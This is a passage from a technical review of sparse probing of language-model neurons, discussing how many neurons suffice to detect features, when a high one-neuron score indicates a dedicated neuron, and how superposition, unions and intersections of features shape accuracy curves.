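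*NeuroActiSep* (2026) measured a related curve for hallucination, where a language model gives a false answer to a factual question. It trained linear probes to detect these answers from 4 to 256 selected feed-forward neurons, and compared each set with 250 random sets that matched its number of neurons in every layer. On the question-answering dataset TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average for every model and set size. But random sets of a few hundred neurons can also recover much of the signal, so the paper treats its selected neurons as an efficient way to read the signal, not as the only neurons that carry it. A signal spread over many neurons also fits the slow rise on CounterFact better than a few neurons dedicated to falsehood would.

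The second failure was on prefixes and suffixes, which a dense probe detected with fairly high accuracy but sparse probes did not. Gurnee and colleagues believe the model doesn't need a dedicated neuron for them, because an affix is a property of a single token and is already contained in the token's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. This can't be the whole explanation, because their plain-text features, such as whether a token is all digits, are also properties of single tokens. They report that the smallest models represent some of the simplest of these features more sparsely than larger models do.

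### Earlier counts of how few neurons suffice

Before researchers applied sparse probes to MLP neurons, they asked a similar question about the entries of a model's hidden states, which they also called neurons. They usually fixed a target accuracy or a share of these neurons to keep, and did not measure how accuracy changed all the way down to a single neuron.

In *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018) studied translation models and language models built from LSTMs, a recurrent design that transformers have since replaced. They trained a linear probe on all the units with two penalties, one favouring few weights and one spreading weight over correlated units. They then ranked the units by the size of their weights and retrained the probe on only the top or bottom 10%, 15% or 20% of units.

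For English parts of speech, the probe on the whole translation model was 93.5% accurate. Using only the top 10% of units (about 200) gave 89.1%, the top 20% gave 91.2%, and the bottom 10% still gave 80.6%. Dalvi and colleagues concluded that the information is spread across the model but skewed towards the top units. However, giving every word its most frequent tag, without any neural network, was right 91.6% of the time, slightly more often than the probe using the top 20% of units. These accuracies therefore depend heavily on knowing which word is present and may reveal little about how the model encodes grammar in context.

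They also counted how many units, starting with the highest-weighted, made up the first quarter of the probe's total weight for each label. Nouns, verbs and adjectives took several dozen units, end-of-sentence markers fewer than ten, and the months of the year only a couple. These counts depend partly on the probe, because its penalty spreads weight over correlated units, which raises the counts.

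Two years later, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, searched directly for the smallest sufficient set of neurons. They joined the hidden states of all layers into one vector, ranked its neurons, and added 1% of them at a time until a retrained probe was nearly as accurate as one using the whole vector. They tested two transformers, BERT and XLNet, and two versions of the older model ELMo, one a transformer and one recurrent. Each cell shows the number of neurons needed to come within 0.5 percentage points of the full probe's accuracy, then the number needed to come within 2.

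| Task | BERT (9,984 units) | XLNet (9,984) | Transformer ELMo (7,168) | ELMo (3,072) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 400 / 250 | 400 / 250 | 430 / 215 | 368 / 153 |
| Word meaning categories | 400 / 250 | 400 / 400 | 716 / 286 | 307 / 307 |
| Dividing a sentence into phrases | 1,000 / 600 | 1,000 / 600 | 860 / 430 | 983 / 614 |
| Detailed syntactic role of each word | 1,500 / 698 | 1,500 / 734 | 2,365 / 716 | 1,014 / 675 |

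The number of neurons a probe needs depends almost as much on the error tolerance as on the task. For syntactic roles in BERT, allowing another 1.5 points of error more than halves the number needed, because hundreds of neurons each improve accuracy only slightly. A "minimal" number of neurons is therefore a cutoff that the researcher chooses on a gradually rising curve.

Durrani and colleagues also compared the top 20% of units with a random 20%, setting all other activations to zero without retraining the probe. The top units gave 90% accuracy on parts of speech in BERT, and the random ones gave 28%. The figures for syntactic roles were 75% and 71%. This smaller gap suggests that information about syntactic roles is spread much more evenly across units. However, because the probe was not retrained, the results also reflect how badly its old weights fit the reduced input.

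To check whether the probes had memorised words, researchers gave every word an arbitrary label and trained the same probes to predict it. For parts of speech in BERT, the full probe scored 14 points higher on the real task than on the arbitrary one, while the probe limited to 400 units scored 32 points higher. The smaller probe kept nearly all of the full probe's accuracy with much less capacity to memorise.

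These counts aren't comparable with $k$ in the Pythia experiments. One set of 400 units has to distinguish all the parts of speech at once, whereas a sparse probe detects a single yes-or-no feature. The units in BERT and XLNet are also coordinates of the residual stream, where even a feature with a dedicated MLP neuron may be spread over many coordinates.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) probed 9,216 of BERT's hidden-state entries for signs that a language model had written a text. For each of six text generators, between 45 and 62 entries kept reappearing when the selection was repeated. Probes on those entries alone were 86.5% to 97.2% accurate, compared with 90.5% to 98.8% for the full probes. Fewer than 1% of the entries were enough for most of the performance, but each set still had dozens of entries rather than one.

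### Curves on newer models

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) report scores for MLP neurons in newer models at several values of $k$. They ran an existing suite of 113 yes-or-no tasks, including sentiment, toxicity, programming languages and factual recall, on eight models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families. They treated each neuron as two units, one for positive activations and one for negative, because the two often have different meanings in these gated MLPs. They selected units by mean difference.

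The probes are scored by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 0.5, whatever the share of positives. From $k=1$ to $k=16$, the average AUC rose from 0.883 to 0.925 in Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the highest scores, and from 0.837 to 0.886 in Qwen 3 1.7B, the model with the lowest. The gain was between 0.041 and 0.049 in all eight models. As in Pythia, one neuron accounts for most of the probe's performance on average, and the rest add a modest amount.

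Another table in the same paper gives 0.856 for Llama 3.1 8B at $k=1$. The difference of 0.027 is slightly larger than the whole gain from $k=1$ to $k=4$, so the starting point is not reliable to three decimal places. Shabalin and Piotrowski also chose the best layer for each task by test score, which biases all the values somewhat upward.

A second experiment used 1,500 two-word phrases, with the kind of negative examples that Gurnee and colleagues had used for compound words. The curves are much steeper. The phrase scores below come from the first layer.

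| Tasks and model | k=1 | k=8 | k=16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 tasks, Gemma 3 4B | 0.877 | – | 0.919 |
| 113 tasks, Qwen 3 4B | 0.864 | – | 0.909 |
| 1,500 phrases, Gemma 3 4B | 0.891 | 0.991 | – |
| 1,500 phrases, Qwen 3 4B | 0.946 | 0.995 | – |

Converting the four rows to squared separation, $D^2$, shows a difference that a plot could hide because all four start fairly high. For two normal distributions with equal spread, $\text{AUC} = \Phi(D/\sqrt{2})$. In Gemma 3 4B, the average over the 113 tasks gives a squared separation of 2.7 with one neuron and 3.9 with sixteen, so the first neuron supplies about 69% of the total. For the phrases, the squared separation rises from 3.0 with one neuron to 11.2 with only eight, and the first supplies 27%. In Qwen 3 4B, the first neuron's share is 68% for the 113 tasks and 39% for the phrases. These figures are rough because they treat an average over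 many tasks as a single task. The one-neuron values may also be low partly because the top-ranked neuron need not be the best single detector. Even so, the gap between the two kinds of task is large, and for phrases most of the separation comes from neurons after the first.

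## When a high score from one neuron indicates a dedicated neuron

If a probe on one neuron scores almost as well as a dense probe on the whole layer, a natural conclusion is that the feature has a dedicated neuron. Herbst and colleagues, for example, apply similar reasoning to whole models when they use k-sparse probe scores to infer how polysemantic a model's neurons are.

A high score from one neuron shows only that a threshold on its activation separates the positive examples from the negative ones in a particular dataset. A dedicated neuron must also stay inactive on everything else the model might read, and most of that is missing from the dataset. The imagined neurons described earlier each respond to one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. A probe for the Python feature would score perfectly on such a neuron as long as the negative examples included no romance novels.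 Comparing this probe with a dense one wouldn't expose the problem, because both probes use the same examples.

### Neurons for French, Go code and patents

The best evidence for dedicated neurons comes from context features. Here, too, a high score is not enough to show that a neuron is dedicated, because the probe uses each neuron's average over a passage, which doesn't show which tokens activated it. Suppose a neuron activates on 10% of French tokens, perhaps only certain nouns, and on 1% of other tokens. In a passage of 400 tokens, it activates about 40 times if the text is French and about 4 times otherwise. If tokens are independent, the standard deviations of those counts are about 6 and 2, so a probe on the average would almost never be wrong, even though the neuron misses 90% of individual French tokens.

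Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem by recording activations token by token. They found neurons that activate almost only on French text, on code in the programming language Go, or on US patent documents. They also compared activations on the same token in different contexts. Many programming languages use the keyword "return", but a neuron in layer 6 of Pythia 1B activates on it only in Go code, so the neuron is not just detecting words that are common in Go.

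To test whether the model uses these neurons, they ablated one neuron, fixing its activation at zero on every token, and measured the change in the model's loss. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct next token. In Pythia 70M, which has 12,288 neurons, ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8% on average. Starting from a loss of 3, that increase would lower the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. Ablating a context neuron left the loss in other contexts nearly unchanged.

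In Pythia 6.9B, which has 524,288 neurons, ablating one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues don't specify the context for this figure. Their additional examples from that model are neurons for the source of a document, not its language, so the two percentages may not be directly comparable. The effect may be smaller because other neurons in the larger model carry overlapping information. Consistent with this, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that amplifying sets of language neurons disturbed the predictions of smaller models more, and suggests that smaller models may localise language identity more strongly.

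Even the clearest context neurons have exceptions. The French neuron also activates on French names in other languages, and many code neurons are inactive inside comments. Gurnee and colleagues believe these neurons are monosemantic but stress that this is extremely hard to prove, because one would need to define what counts as French and then search billions of tokens for rare features that also activate the neuron. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) identified neurons for British English, religious texts, astronomy and code using a different method, which approximates how attention passes information about the surrounding text to each neuron.

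A high score can also come from a neuron that the model barely uses. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) searched many training checkpoints of Pythia 70M for single neurons that distinguish German from English. They used equal numbers of activations from each language, so the baseline F1 was 0.67. They found 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, that reached an F1 of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. Most of the early ones soon lost this ability, and for most of the 229, ablating the neuron had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

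The best German neuron reached an F1 of 0.97. In the fully trained model, ablating it by fixing its activation at the average for English text raised the loss on German text by more than 10%. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13, but ablating it at checkpoint 20 raised the loss by only 0.4%. The effect of ablation grew at least 25-fold while the probe's score had little room left to improve. Part of the growth occurred because later-layer neurons that complete common German three-token sequences came to depend on the German neuron.

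### Compound words and easy negative examples

The single neurons that scored almost perfectly on compound words were not dedicated, since they also activated on many unrelated phrases. They could still score well because the probe for "prime factors", for example, only had to distinguish that phrase from "prime" followed by another word and "factors" preceded by another word. One neuron in Pythia 70M that activates on "prime factors" also activates on "International Coven", apparently the beginning of "International Covenant". The neurons for "social security" sometimes activated more strongly on other phrases than on "social security".

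A rough calculation shows why such neurons are easy to find. If each neuron in a layer of 8,192, the size of a layer in Pythia 1B, activated on a random 1% of all two-word phrases, about 82 neurons would activate on "prime factors". Each of them would also activate on about 1% of the negative examples. With 20% positive examples, each would have perfect recall, a precision of 0.96 and an F1 of 0.98. The layer would then contain about 82 excellent detectors for the compound, but in text with a million different phrases, each would activate on about 10,000 of them.

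The phrases that activate a real neuron aren't random, but the example fits the observation that many individual neurons did well on each compound. It also shows that an excellent score is weak evidence of a dedicated neuron when the negatives cover only a narrow range of text. Negatives that share one word with the compound rule out neurons that detect just "prime" or just "factors", but they leave out nearly all the other phrases that might activate a polysemantic neuron.

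### A test on 1,500 phrases

Shabalin and Piotrowski used their 1,500 two-word phrases to check both how well the selected neurons score and what they detect. They drew the phrases from FineWeb, a large collection of web text, and kept those that occurred at least 3,000 times and had enough negative examples. From the remaining 11,614, they chose the 1,500 whose two words occur together most disproportionately often. They probed the first six layers, using 1,600 positive and 1,600 negative examples for each phrase.

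They compared neurons with the latents of a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a large dictionary of latents, only a few of which are active at once. For each phrase, they took the best one-unit probe from the six layers and found the text that most strongly activates its neuron or latent. The last column below shows how often that text contained the phrase.

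| Model and unit | Average AUC at k=1, by layer | Strongest activation contains the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.854–0.891 | 0.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.964–0.988 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.946–0.960 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder latents | 0.977–0.992 | 21.7% |

The main text reports a mean AUC of 0.988 for the neurons but does not state $k$. In the appendix, no layer of Gemma 3 4B comes close to that mean with one neuron, but with eight neurons the layer means range from 0.982 to 0.991. The 0.988 may come from probes on several neurons, or from choosing the best layer separately for each phrase. Either way, it should not be read as the typical score of a single Gemma neuron.

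The Qwen neurons are the clearer example of a high score without a dedicated neuron. Each ranks about 95% of positive-negative pairs correctly on average, but its strongest activation almost never occurs on the phrase. Units with similar AUCs can also differ greatly in what they detect. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a second Qwen transcoder with a simpler objective that had about the same AUC as the one in the table but matched only 2.6% of the phrases.

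The match test uses only the text that activates each neuron most strongly. If that text is unrelated to the probed phrase, the neuron isn't dedicated to the phrase, although it might still have a single broader meaning. For example, a neuron for public policy could detect "public health" well but activate most strongly on another policy phrase. A match doesn't prove that the neuron is dedicated either, because it might also activate, more weakly, on unrelated text.

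### Rare features in random samples

Random negative examples cover a wider range of text but contain few examples of any rare feature. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, although more than half of its activations were on section headings.

To see how both can be true, let $q$ be the share of positive examples, $r$ the probe's recall and $f$ the share of negatives that it wrongly flags. Its precision is then

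$$\text{PR} = \frac{r\,q}{r\,q + f\,(1-q)}$$

Suppose that a million tokens of scientific papers include 1,000 title tokens and 1,200 section-heading tokens, and that the neuron activates on all of these and nothing else. Then $r = 1$ and $f$ is about 0.0012. In a dataset where 26% of the tokens are titles, the share in the LaTeX collection, precision is above 0.99. In the papers, $q$ is 0.001 and precision falls to 0.45. The neuron behaves identically in both cases, but titles are much rarer relative to headings in the papers than in the dataset.

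Some features may not appear among the negatives. If an unrelated feature appears once in 100,000 tokens, a random sample of 8,000 negatives has about an 8% chance of including it. If the sample misses it, the probe could have perfect precision on the dataset even if the neuron activates on that feature every time. Gurnee and colleagues found the unrelated phrases for the compound-word neurons by searching 300 million tokens. Even that search was incomplete for the "prime factors" neuron. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

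### What precision and recall add

Two neurons can have the same F1 for opposite reasons. A neuron that activates on every positive example has an F1 of 0.75 if only 60% of its activations are on positives. A neuron that activates only on positives has the same F1 if it activates on 60% of them. F1 alone therefore can't distinguish a neuron that is broader than the label, like the one for passive verbs, from one that is narrower, like the one for most verbs.

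All the compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which is consistent with a neuron having a broader but coherent meaning. A researcher has to examine the false positives to tell a broad neuron from a polysemantic one. If the title neuron's false positives are mostly section headings, it probably represents titles and headings in general and could still be dedicated to that broader feature. If they are unrelated phrases, the neuron is polysemantic.

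The training procedure can also push recall above precision. With 20% positives and the balanced class weights that Gurnee and colleagues used, each positive example counts four times as much as a negative one. A probe trained this way might misclassify 5% of each class, which gives a recall of 0.95 but a precision of only 0.83. The gap comes from the class balance and would appear even if the neuron represented exactly the right feature. It therefore helps to compare precision and recall at several thresholds, as well as the error rates within each class.

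Precision without recall can be just as misleading. A unit can have perfect precision for dogs at a high threshold if the few photographs that activate it most strongly are all of dogs, even if it misses every other dog. *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) compared measures of selectivity for units in AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Precision and a measure based on average activation per class made units look more selective than they were. Even the most selective units missed many images of their object, responded to many images without it, or both.

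Whether a neuron counts as dedicated also depends on how finely we divide features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs. We might call it monosemantic if the category is mammals but polysemantic if we count each species separately. A researcher who calls a neuron dedicated should therefore state the feature and which similar inputs count as examples of it.

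### Checks on a one-neuron score

The most direct improvement is to choose negatives that differ from the positives only in the feature of interest, and then add a broad sample of ordinary text. For example, if a researcher probes for the financial meaning of "bank" and most of the negatives don't contain the word, a neuron that detects only its spelling could score very well. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) suggests this is a realistic risk. In GPT-2, 67.3% of the neurons that detected a particular word form did not distinguish its meanings, and only 0.1% were selective for one meaning.

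A separate experiment in the same paper compared probes on two groups of neurons. Probes identified the right meaning 91.1% of the time with neurons selected for distinguishing meanings, and 41.9% of the time with neurons that did not distinguish them. Probes on both groups detected the word form about equally well, at around 85%, so a dataset that tests only whether the word is present would not show the difference between the groups.

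Another check is to run the chosen neuron over a large body of text and count its activations on each kind of token. The counts should cover the whole range of activation strengths, because the strongest examples can make a neuron look more coherent than it is. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested this by giving a language model ten excerpts that activate one neuron and ten that activate another, then asking it to assign a further excerpt to one of the two. Neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B did about as well as transcoder latents when the excerpts came from the top of the range, but noticeably worse when they came from across the whole range.

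For rare features, Gurnee and colleagues recommend looking at a neuron's strongest activations in text where the feature should be absent. To check a French neuron, for instance, a researcher could search English legal documents, computer code and chemistry papers separately, because an unrelated feature that also activates the neuron might be rare overall but common in one of them.

A neuron's output weights provide evidence that doesn't depend on the probe's dataset. Multiplying them by the matrix that turns the residual stream into token scores shows which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that always activate on punctuation at the end of a sentence. As expected, these neurons raise the probability of most tokens that start with a capital letter and lower it for most lowercase tokens. But the lowercase tokens they promote most include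 "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that the neurons also help the model write web addresses, a use that might not have been found by looking only at what activates them.

Ablating the neuron can show whether the model relies on it. A researcher should measure the loss on text that contains the feature and on text that doesn't, then repeat the ablation with randomly chosen neurons for comparison. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) did this for sets of neurons linked to particular cultures. Ablating them made the models worse at predicting text about those cultures, while ablating random neurons had a negligible effect.

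Neurons that activate selectively for a language don't always have a selective effect on it when ablated. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) used LAPE, which selects neurons that activate mainly for one or a few languages. For some programming languages, ablating the selected neurons did not harm predictions in that language more than in others. The problem was greatest for languages such as C# and Java, which have much in common with several others. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) describes a similar finding by Le and Li for human languages, where intervening directly on neurons chosen by LAPE had almost no language-specific effect. These experiments ablated sets of neurons chosen by their activations, so they don't contradict the results for the French and Go neurons, but they do show that each candidate needs its own test.

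A weak ablation effect is harder to interpret than a strong one. Gurnee and colleagues found that ablating individual neurons for people's gender, occupation and life status had little effect on the model's ability to classify people by those attributes. They suggest that an earlier part of the model may already have computed the attribute, or that other neurons carry it redundantly. In either case, the neuron could still be selective for the attribute. To test for redundancy, a researcher could ablate the best neuron together with the next-best ones. If the loss rises only when several are ablated, several neurons encode the feature, even though one was enough for the probe.

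## When gradual gains indicate superposition and what else produces them

For some features, a probe does poorly with one neuron and much better with several. This could mean that the layer stores the feature in superposition, sharing its neurons with unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues warn that the same pattern also fits a feature composed of simpler ones that each have their own neuron. The neurons they examined for the compound word "social security" are the clearest example of what superposition would look like in a real model.

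### The "social security" neurons

Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same early layer that activate on "social security" but mostly stay inactive when only one of the two words is present. All three also activate on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly than on "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron isolates that phrase. But the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination they observed, because an unrelated phrase that strongly activates one of the neurons rarely activates the other two.

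Extending the earlier rough calculation shows how quickly extra neurons can raise precision. If each neuron activates on "social security" and on a random 1% of a million other phrases, about 100 of those other phrases activate both of any two neurons, and about one activates all of any three. If all phrases are equally common and the probe flags only phrases that activate all its neurons, its precision is 0.0001 with one neuron, 0.01 with two, 0.5 with three and 0.99 with four.

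However, on a balanced dataset with random phrases as negatives, one of these neurons alone would be 99.5% accurate. The same encoding can therefore produce a steep curve on one dataset and an almost flat one on another, so the compound words' high scores at $k=1$ aren't evidence against superposition.

### Why mutually exclusive features suit this code

When two features, A and B, have overlapping directions, reading one picks up some of the other. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two forms of this interference. In alternating interference, only B is present, and the model must avoid falsely detecting A. In simultaneous interference, both are present, and the model must detect each at the right strength.

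Suppose the directions for features A and B overlap by 0.3. Reading along A's direction gives 1 when only A is present, 0.3 when only B is present, and 1.3 when both are. Subtracting 0.3 and applying a ReLU removes the false signal from B alone. But the reading is now 0.7 for A alone and 1.0 for A with B, although A is equally present in both cases. If four features like B occur together without A, their reading before the subtraction is 1.2, which is higher than the reading of 1 for A alone.

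Two-word phrases avoid simultaneous interference because exactly one ends at any given token. Rare features that occur independently rarely interfere simultaneously. If each of two features is present with a small probability $p$, the chance that exactly one is present is about $2p$, while the chance that both are is $p^2$. Making the features ten times rarer therefore makes simultaneous interference a hundred times rarer.

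Gurnee and colleagues also give an idealised construction that stores any number $n$ of mutually exclusive on-off features in two dimensions. It spaces their directions evenly around a circle of radius $\alpha$. To read a feature, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, adds a bias $b$ and applies a ReLU. Every feature reads as exactly 1 when present and 0 when absent if

$$\alpha^2\left(1-\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}\right) = 1, \qquad b = -\alpha^2\cos\frac{2\pi}{n}$$

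For five features, $\alpha^2$ is about 1.45 and $b$ is about −0.45. If two features that are not neighbours on the circle occur together, both read as 0, and the absent feature between them reads as 0.45. Mutually exclusive features never cause this error.

On-off features also suit superposition better than features that vary in strength, because a weak signal from the right feature can look like interference from a strong signal of another. Phrases are easy to treat as on or off. A neuron can detect "social security" from just the current token and information about the previous one, which attention can supply. Recognising French may require many small clues, so the model may represent it as a matter of degree. Gurnee and colleagues use these differences to explain why phrases are well suited to superposition and why languages might get dedicated neurons.

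### Unions and intersections of simpler features

Composition can produce a gradual curve without any overlap between directions. Suppose a layer has no neuron for athletes in general but has one for each of five sports, which activates on every athlete in that sport and on no one else. Half the people in a dataset are athletes, divided evenly among the sports. A probe that uses $k$ of these neurons then has an accuracy of $0.5 + 0.1k$, which rises in a straight line from 0.6 with one neuron to 1.0 with all five.

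An intersection behaves differently. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. Suppose half the examples have all three attributes and the other half are spread evenly over the remaining seven combinations. Each neuron activates on every positive example, but also on three of the seven negative combinations. A probe that uses two of the neurons gets only one combination wrong, and a probe that uses all three gets none wrong. The table gives the results for both examples.

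| k | Union: accuracy | Union: precision / recall | Intersection: accuracy | Intersection: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 / 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.70 / 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 1.00 / 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.88 / 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 1.00 / 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

In both examples, every neuron is dedicated to one feature and the layer holds no more features than neurons. A researcher who saw only the accuracy columns could easily mistake either example for superposition. The union's gains would look even more gradual on a plot of F1, which rises from 0.33 to 1.0.

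The intersection's curve also depends heavily on the choice of negatives. If every negative lacks exactly one of the three attributes, and each is missing equally often, accuracy rises from 0.67 to 0.83 to 1.0 as neurons are added, a straight line like the union's. If the negatives are random people and only one in a thousand plays soccer, the soccer neuron alone is 99.95% accurate and the curve is flat.

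A compound word is an intersection of two conditions. For "social security", the previous token must be "social" and the current one must be "security". A layer could have a neuron for each condition. But half the negatives in the probing dataset contain the first word and half contain the second, so each of these neurons would activate on half of the negatives. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found mostly stayed inactive on both kinds of negatives, so this simple form of composition can't explain them.

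### Rotated features and weak correlates

Features can also be distributed because their directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two features in two neurons, rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron responds to both features, but the feature directions are still perpendicular, so the features don't interfere with each other. If each feature is present in a random half of the examples, a probe on one neuron detects the first feature with an accuracy of 0.75, and a probe on both neurons detects it perfectly.

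This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by the features' directions rather than by how individual neurons behave. Under their definition, taken from Prieto and colleagues, every feature in a set must overlap with at least one other, and a single decoder must recover all of them to a chosen accuracy. The rotated pair fails the overlap requirement.

Gurnee and colleagues would be surprised if features were rotated like this in an MLP layer with enough neurons for all of them, because features that share a neuron also share its nonlinearity and can interfere with each other. But according to *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally, because of noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activations.

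A gradual rise may also come from weak correlates of the label, even if the layer doesn't represent the labelled feature. The falsehood probe that kept improving up to about 1,024 neurons may be such a case, if it was detecting signs of surprise. Adding neurons that carry weak correlates raises accuracy gradually, just as adding neurons from an evenly spread code does. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to break the correlation in the data, for example by testing the probe on surprising truths and familiar misconceptions, many of which a probe that detects only surprise would misclassify.

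### Testing the explanations

Gurnee and colleagues suggest looking at which of the chosen neurons activate together. In a union, each positive example activates only the neuron for its own subtype, so a soccer player activates the soccer neuron but not the baseball one. In a superposed code like that for "social security", the same few neurons all activate on each positive example.

This test works less well when subtypes overlap, as with an athlete who plays two sports. It also doesn't distinguish superposition from an intersection, because every living female soccer player activates all three of the relevant neurons. Precision and recall don't distinguish them either. In the table, the union has perfect precision and low recall at $k=1$, while the intersection has perfect recall and low precision. The compound-word neurons had higher recall than precision, which counts against a union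 but fits either an intersection or superposition.

To separate those two, a researcher has to look at what else activates each neuron. If the layer represents an intersection, the neuron for living people should activate on living people of every sex and occupation. Polysemantic neurons should also activate on unrelated texts. One method is to cluster the texts that activate a neuron and check whether the clusters are related. Gurnee and colleagues contrast a neuron that activates on knives, forks and spoons, which share a broader meaning, with one that activates on dice and poetry. They admit that deciding what counts as a shared meaning is subjective.

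Gurnee and colleagues also compared neurons with a random basis in an early layer of Pythia 1B. They used five random matrices, each mixing all 8,192 neurons in the layer, and averaged the results. The 50 best neurons for each compound word outperformed the 50 best random axes, so the features can't have an arbitrary orientation relative to the neurons.

They believe the test understates the advantage of real neurons, because telling a compound from phrases that share one of its words is easy and other clues in the context may help the random axes. But an advantage over random axes doesn't establish superposition, because dedicated neurons and the neurons in an intersection would have one too. Even the pair rotated by 45 degrees would have one, because each feature's projection onto each of the two neurons is about 0.71 of its length, compared with about 0.01 for a typical random axis in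 a layer this size.

For compound words, the logistic loss stopped improving once the probe had a certain number of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model may need more neurons than a probe needs to classify well. If the weakest activation on "social security" is only slightly above the strongest activation on another phrase, a threshold can still separate them, but later layers will receive a noisy signal. Additional neurons can widen the gap, so the point where the loss stops improving might indicate how many neurons the model uses for the compound.

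One reason to doubt this estimate is that the loss also bent when the probe read random mixtures of neurons, although it was generally higher there. Those mixtures are not units of the model, so a bend alone is not enough to count the neurons the model uses. The bend may also partly reflect the size of the training set. As a standard approximation, each extra weight in a logistic regression adds about $1/(2n)$ to the held-out loss when there are $n$ training examples. With 8,000 examples, a neuron that lowers the true loss by less than about 0.00006 would seem useless. Even if the count were right, it would not show how the neurons encode the feature. In the athlete example, the loss stops falling at $k=5$ because there are five dedicated neurons.

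### The case for more features than neurons

Even if tests convinced us that several polysemantic neurons jointly encode a feature, they would not show that the layer holds more features than neurons, because each accuracy curve describes only one feature. Gurnee and colleagues measured 21 compound words, while each layer of Pythia 1B has 8,192 neurons.

Collecting more curves would not establish superposition either, unless the features were independent. If a layer had 20 neurons, each dedicated to one attribute, its attributes could form 1,140 combinations of three. For each combination, a probe on the three corresponding neurons could perfectly detect when all three attributes were present. The layer would have 57 times as many detectable labels as neurons, without any superposition.

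Gurnee and colleagues therefore make a separate argument based on how much information a language model must hold. Internet text contains an enormous number of phrases, facts and repeated patterns, and models respond appropriately to many of them. For example, GPT-3 has about 5 million neurons and, they suggest, probably holds information about more people than that. Most people's names take up several tokens. In their view, adding token embeddings could not give the model the right information about every person, so it needs a nonlinear step to recognise each name as a sequence and retrieve the facts about that person.

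This argument is plausible, but nobody has counted those features. It also depends on many people needing features of their own. A compositional code could distinguish many people through combinations of shared features, such as nationality and occupation, although it would still need some way to connect each name to the right combination.

The weights provide further indirect evidence. In the circle construction, storing more features requires larger weights and more negative biases. With five features, $\alpha^2$ is 1.45 and $b$ is −0.45, but with 100 features they are about 507 and −506. Gurnee and colleagues looked for a similar pattern by multiplying the size of each neuron's input weights by its bias. The early layers stood out in every model, and they conclude that roughly the first quarter of the layers uses much more superposition than the rest. They call this evidence only suggestive,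 because other factors could produce the same weights and because the construction describes how the residual stream stores features, not how a layer could compute more features than it has neurons.

### When even a dense probe stays low

In the cases so far, adding neurons eventually produced a good probe. But a layer can represent a feature linearly even when a linear probe can't read it, so a low score from a dense probe doesn't show that the layer lacks the feature.

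*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers have often treated as equivalent. Linear representation means that the activations are a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activations recovers each feature's strength to within a fixed error.

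They can come apart in a single neuron. Let its activation be

$$a = x_1 + 2x_2$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are on-off features. The four combinations give activations of 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the activation identifies both features exactly. A threshold between 1 and 2 detects $x_2$ perfectly. But $x_1$ is present at 1 and 3 and absent at 0 and 2, so no single threshold can exceed an accuracy of 0.75 if the combinations are equally common. If every neuron in a layer were a copy of this one, the curve for $x_1$ would stay flat at 0.75 up to the dense probe, even though the layer contains complete information about $x_1$.

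How well a linear readout seems to work depends on how we measure its success. In another example from Shi and colleagues, one neuron holds the difference between two independent on-off features, $a = x_1 - x_2$. The best linear estimate of $x_1$ explains only half of its variance, however rare the features are. A ReLU on the same activation explains nearly all of it when the features are rare. A sparse probe for $x_1$ would also do well in that case, because it only needs a threshold, not an estimate of the feature's strength. With a threshold of 0.5, it would fail only when both features are present.

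Garg and colleagues calculate how many neurons $d$ a layer needs to make all $M$ of its features linearly accessible when up to $s$ of them are present at once. If each present feature adds interference of up to $\mu$ to a reading, the total can reach about $s\mu$. To keep the total below an error $\varepsilon$, the overlaps must be below $\varepsilon/s$. Fitting $M$ random directions with overlaps that small takes on the order of $\log M / \mu^2$ neurons, so

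$$d \sim \frac{s^2 \log M}{\varepsilon^2}$$

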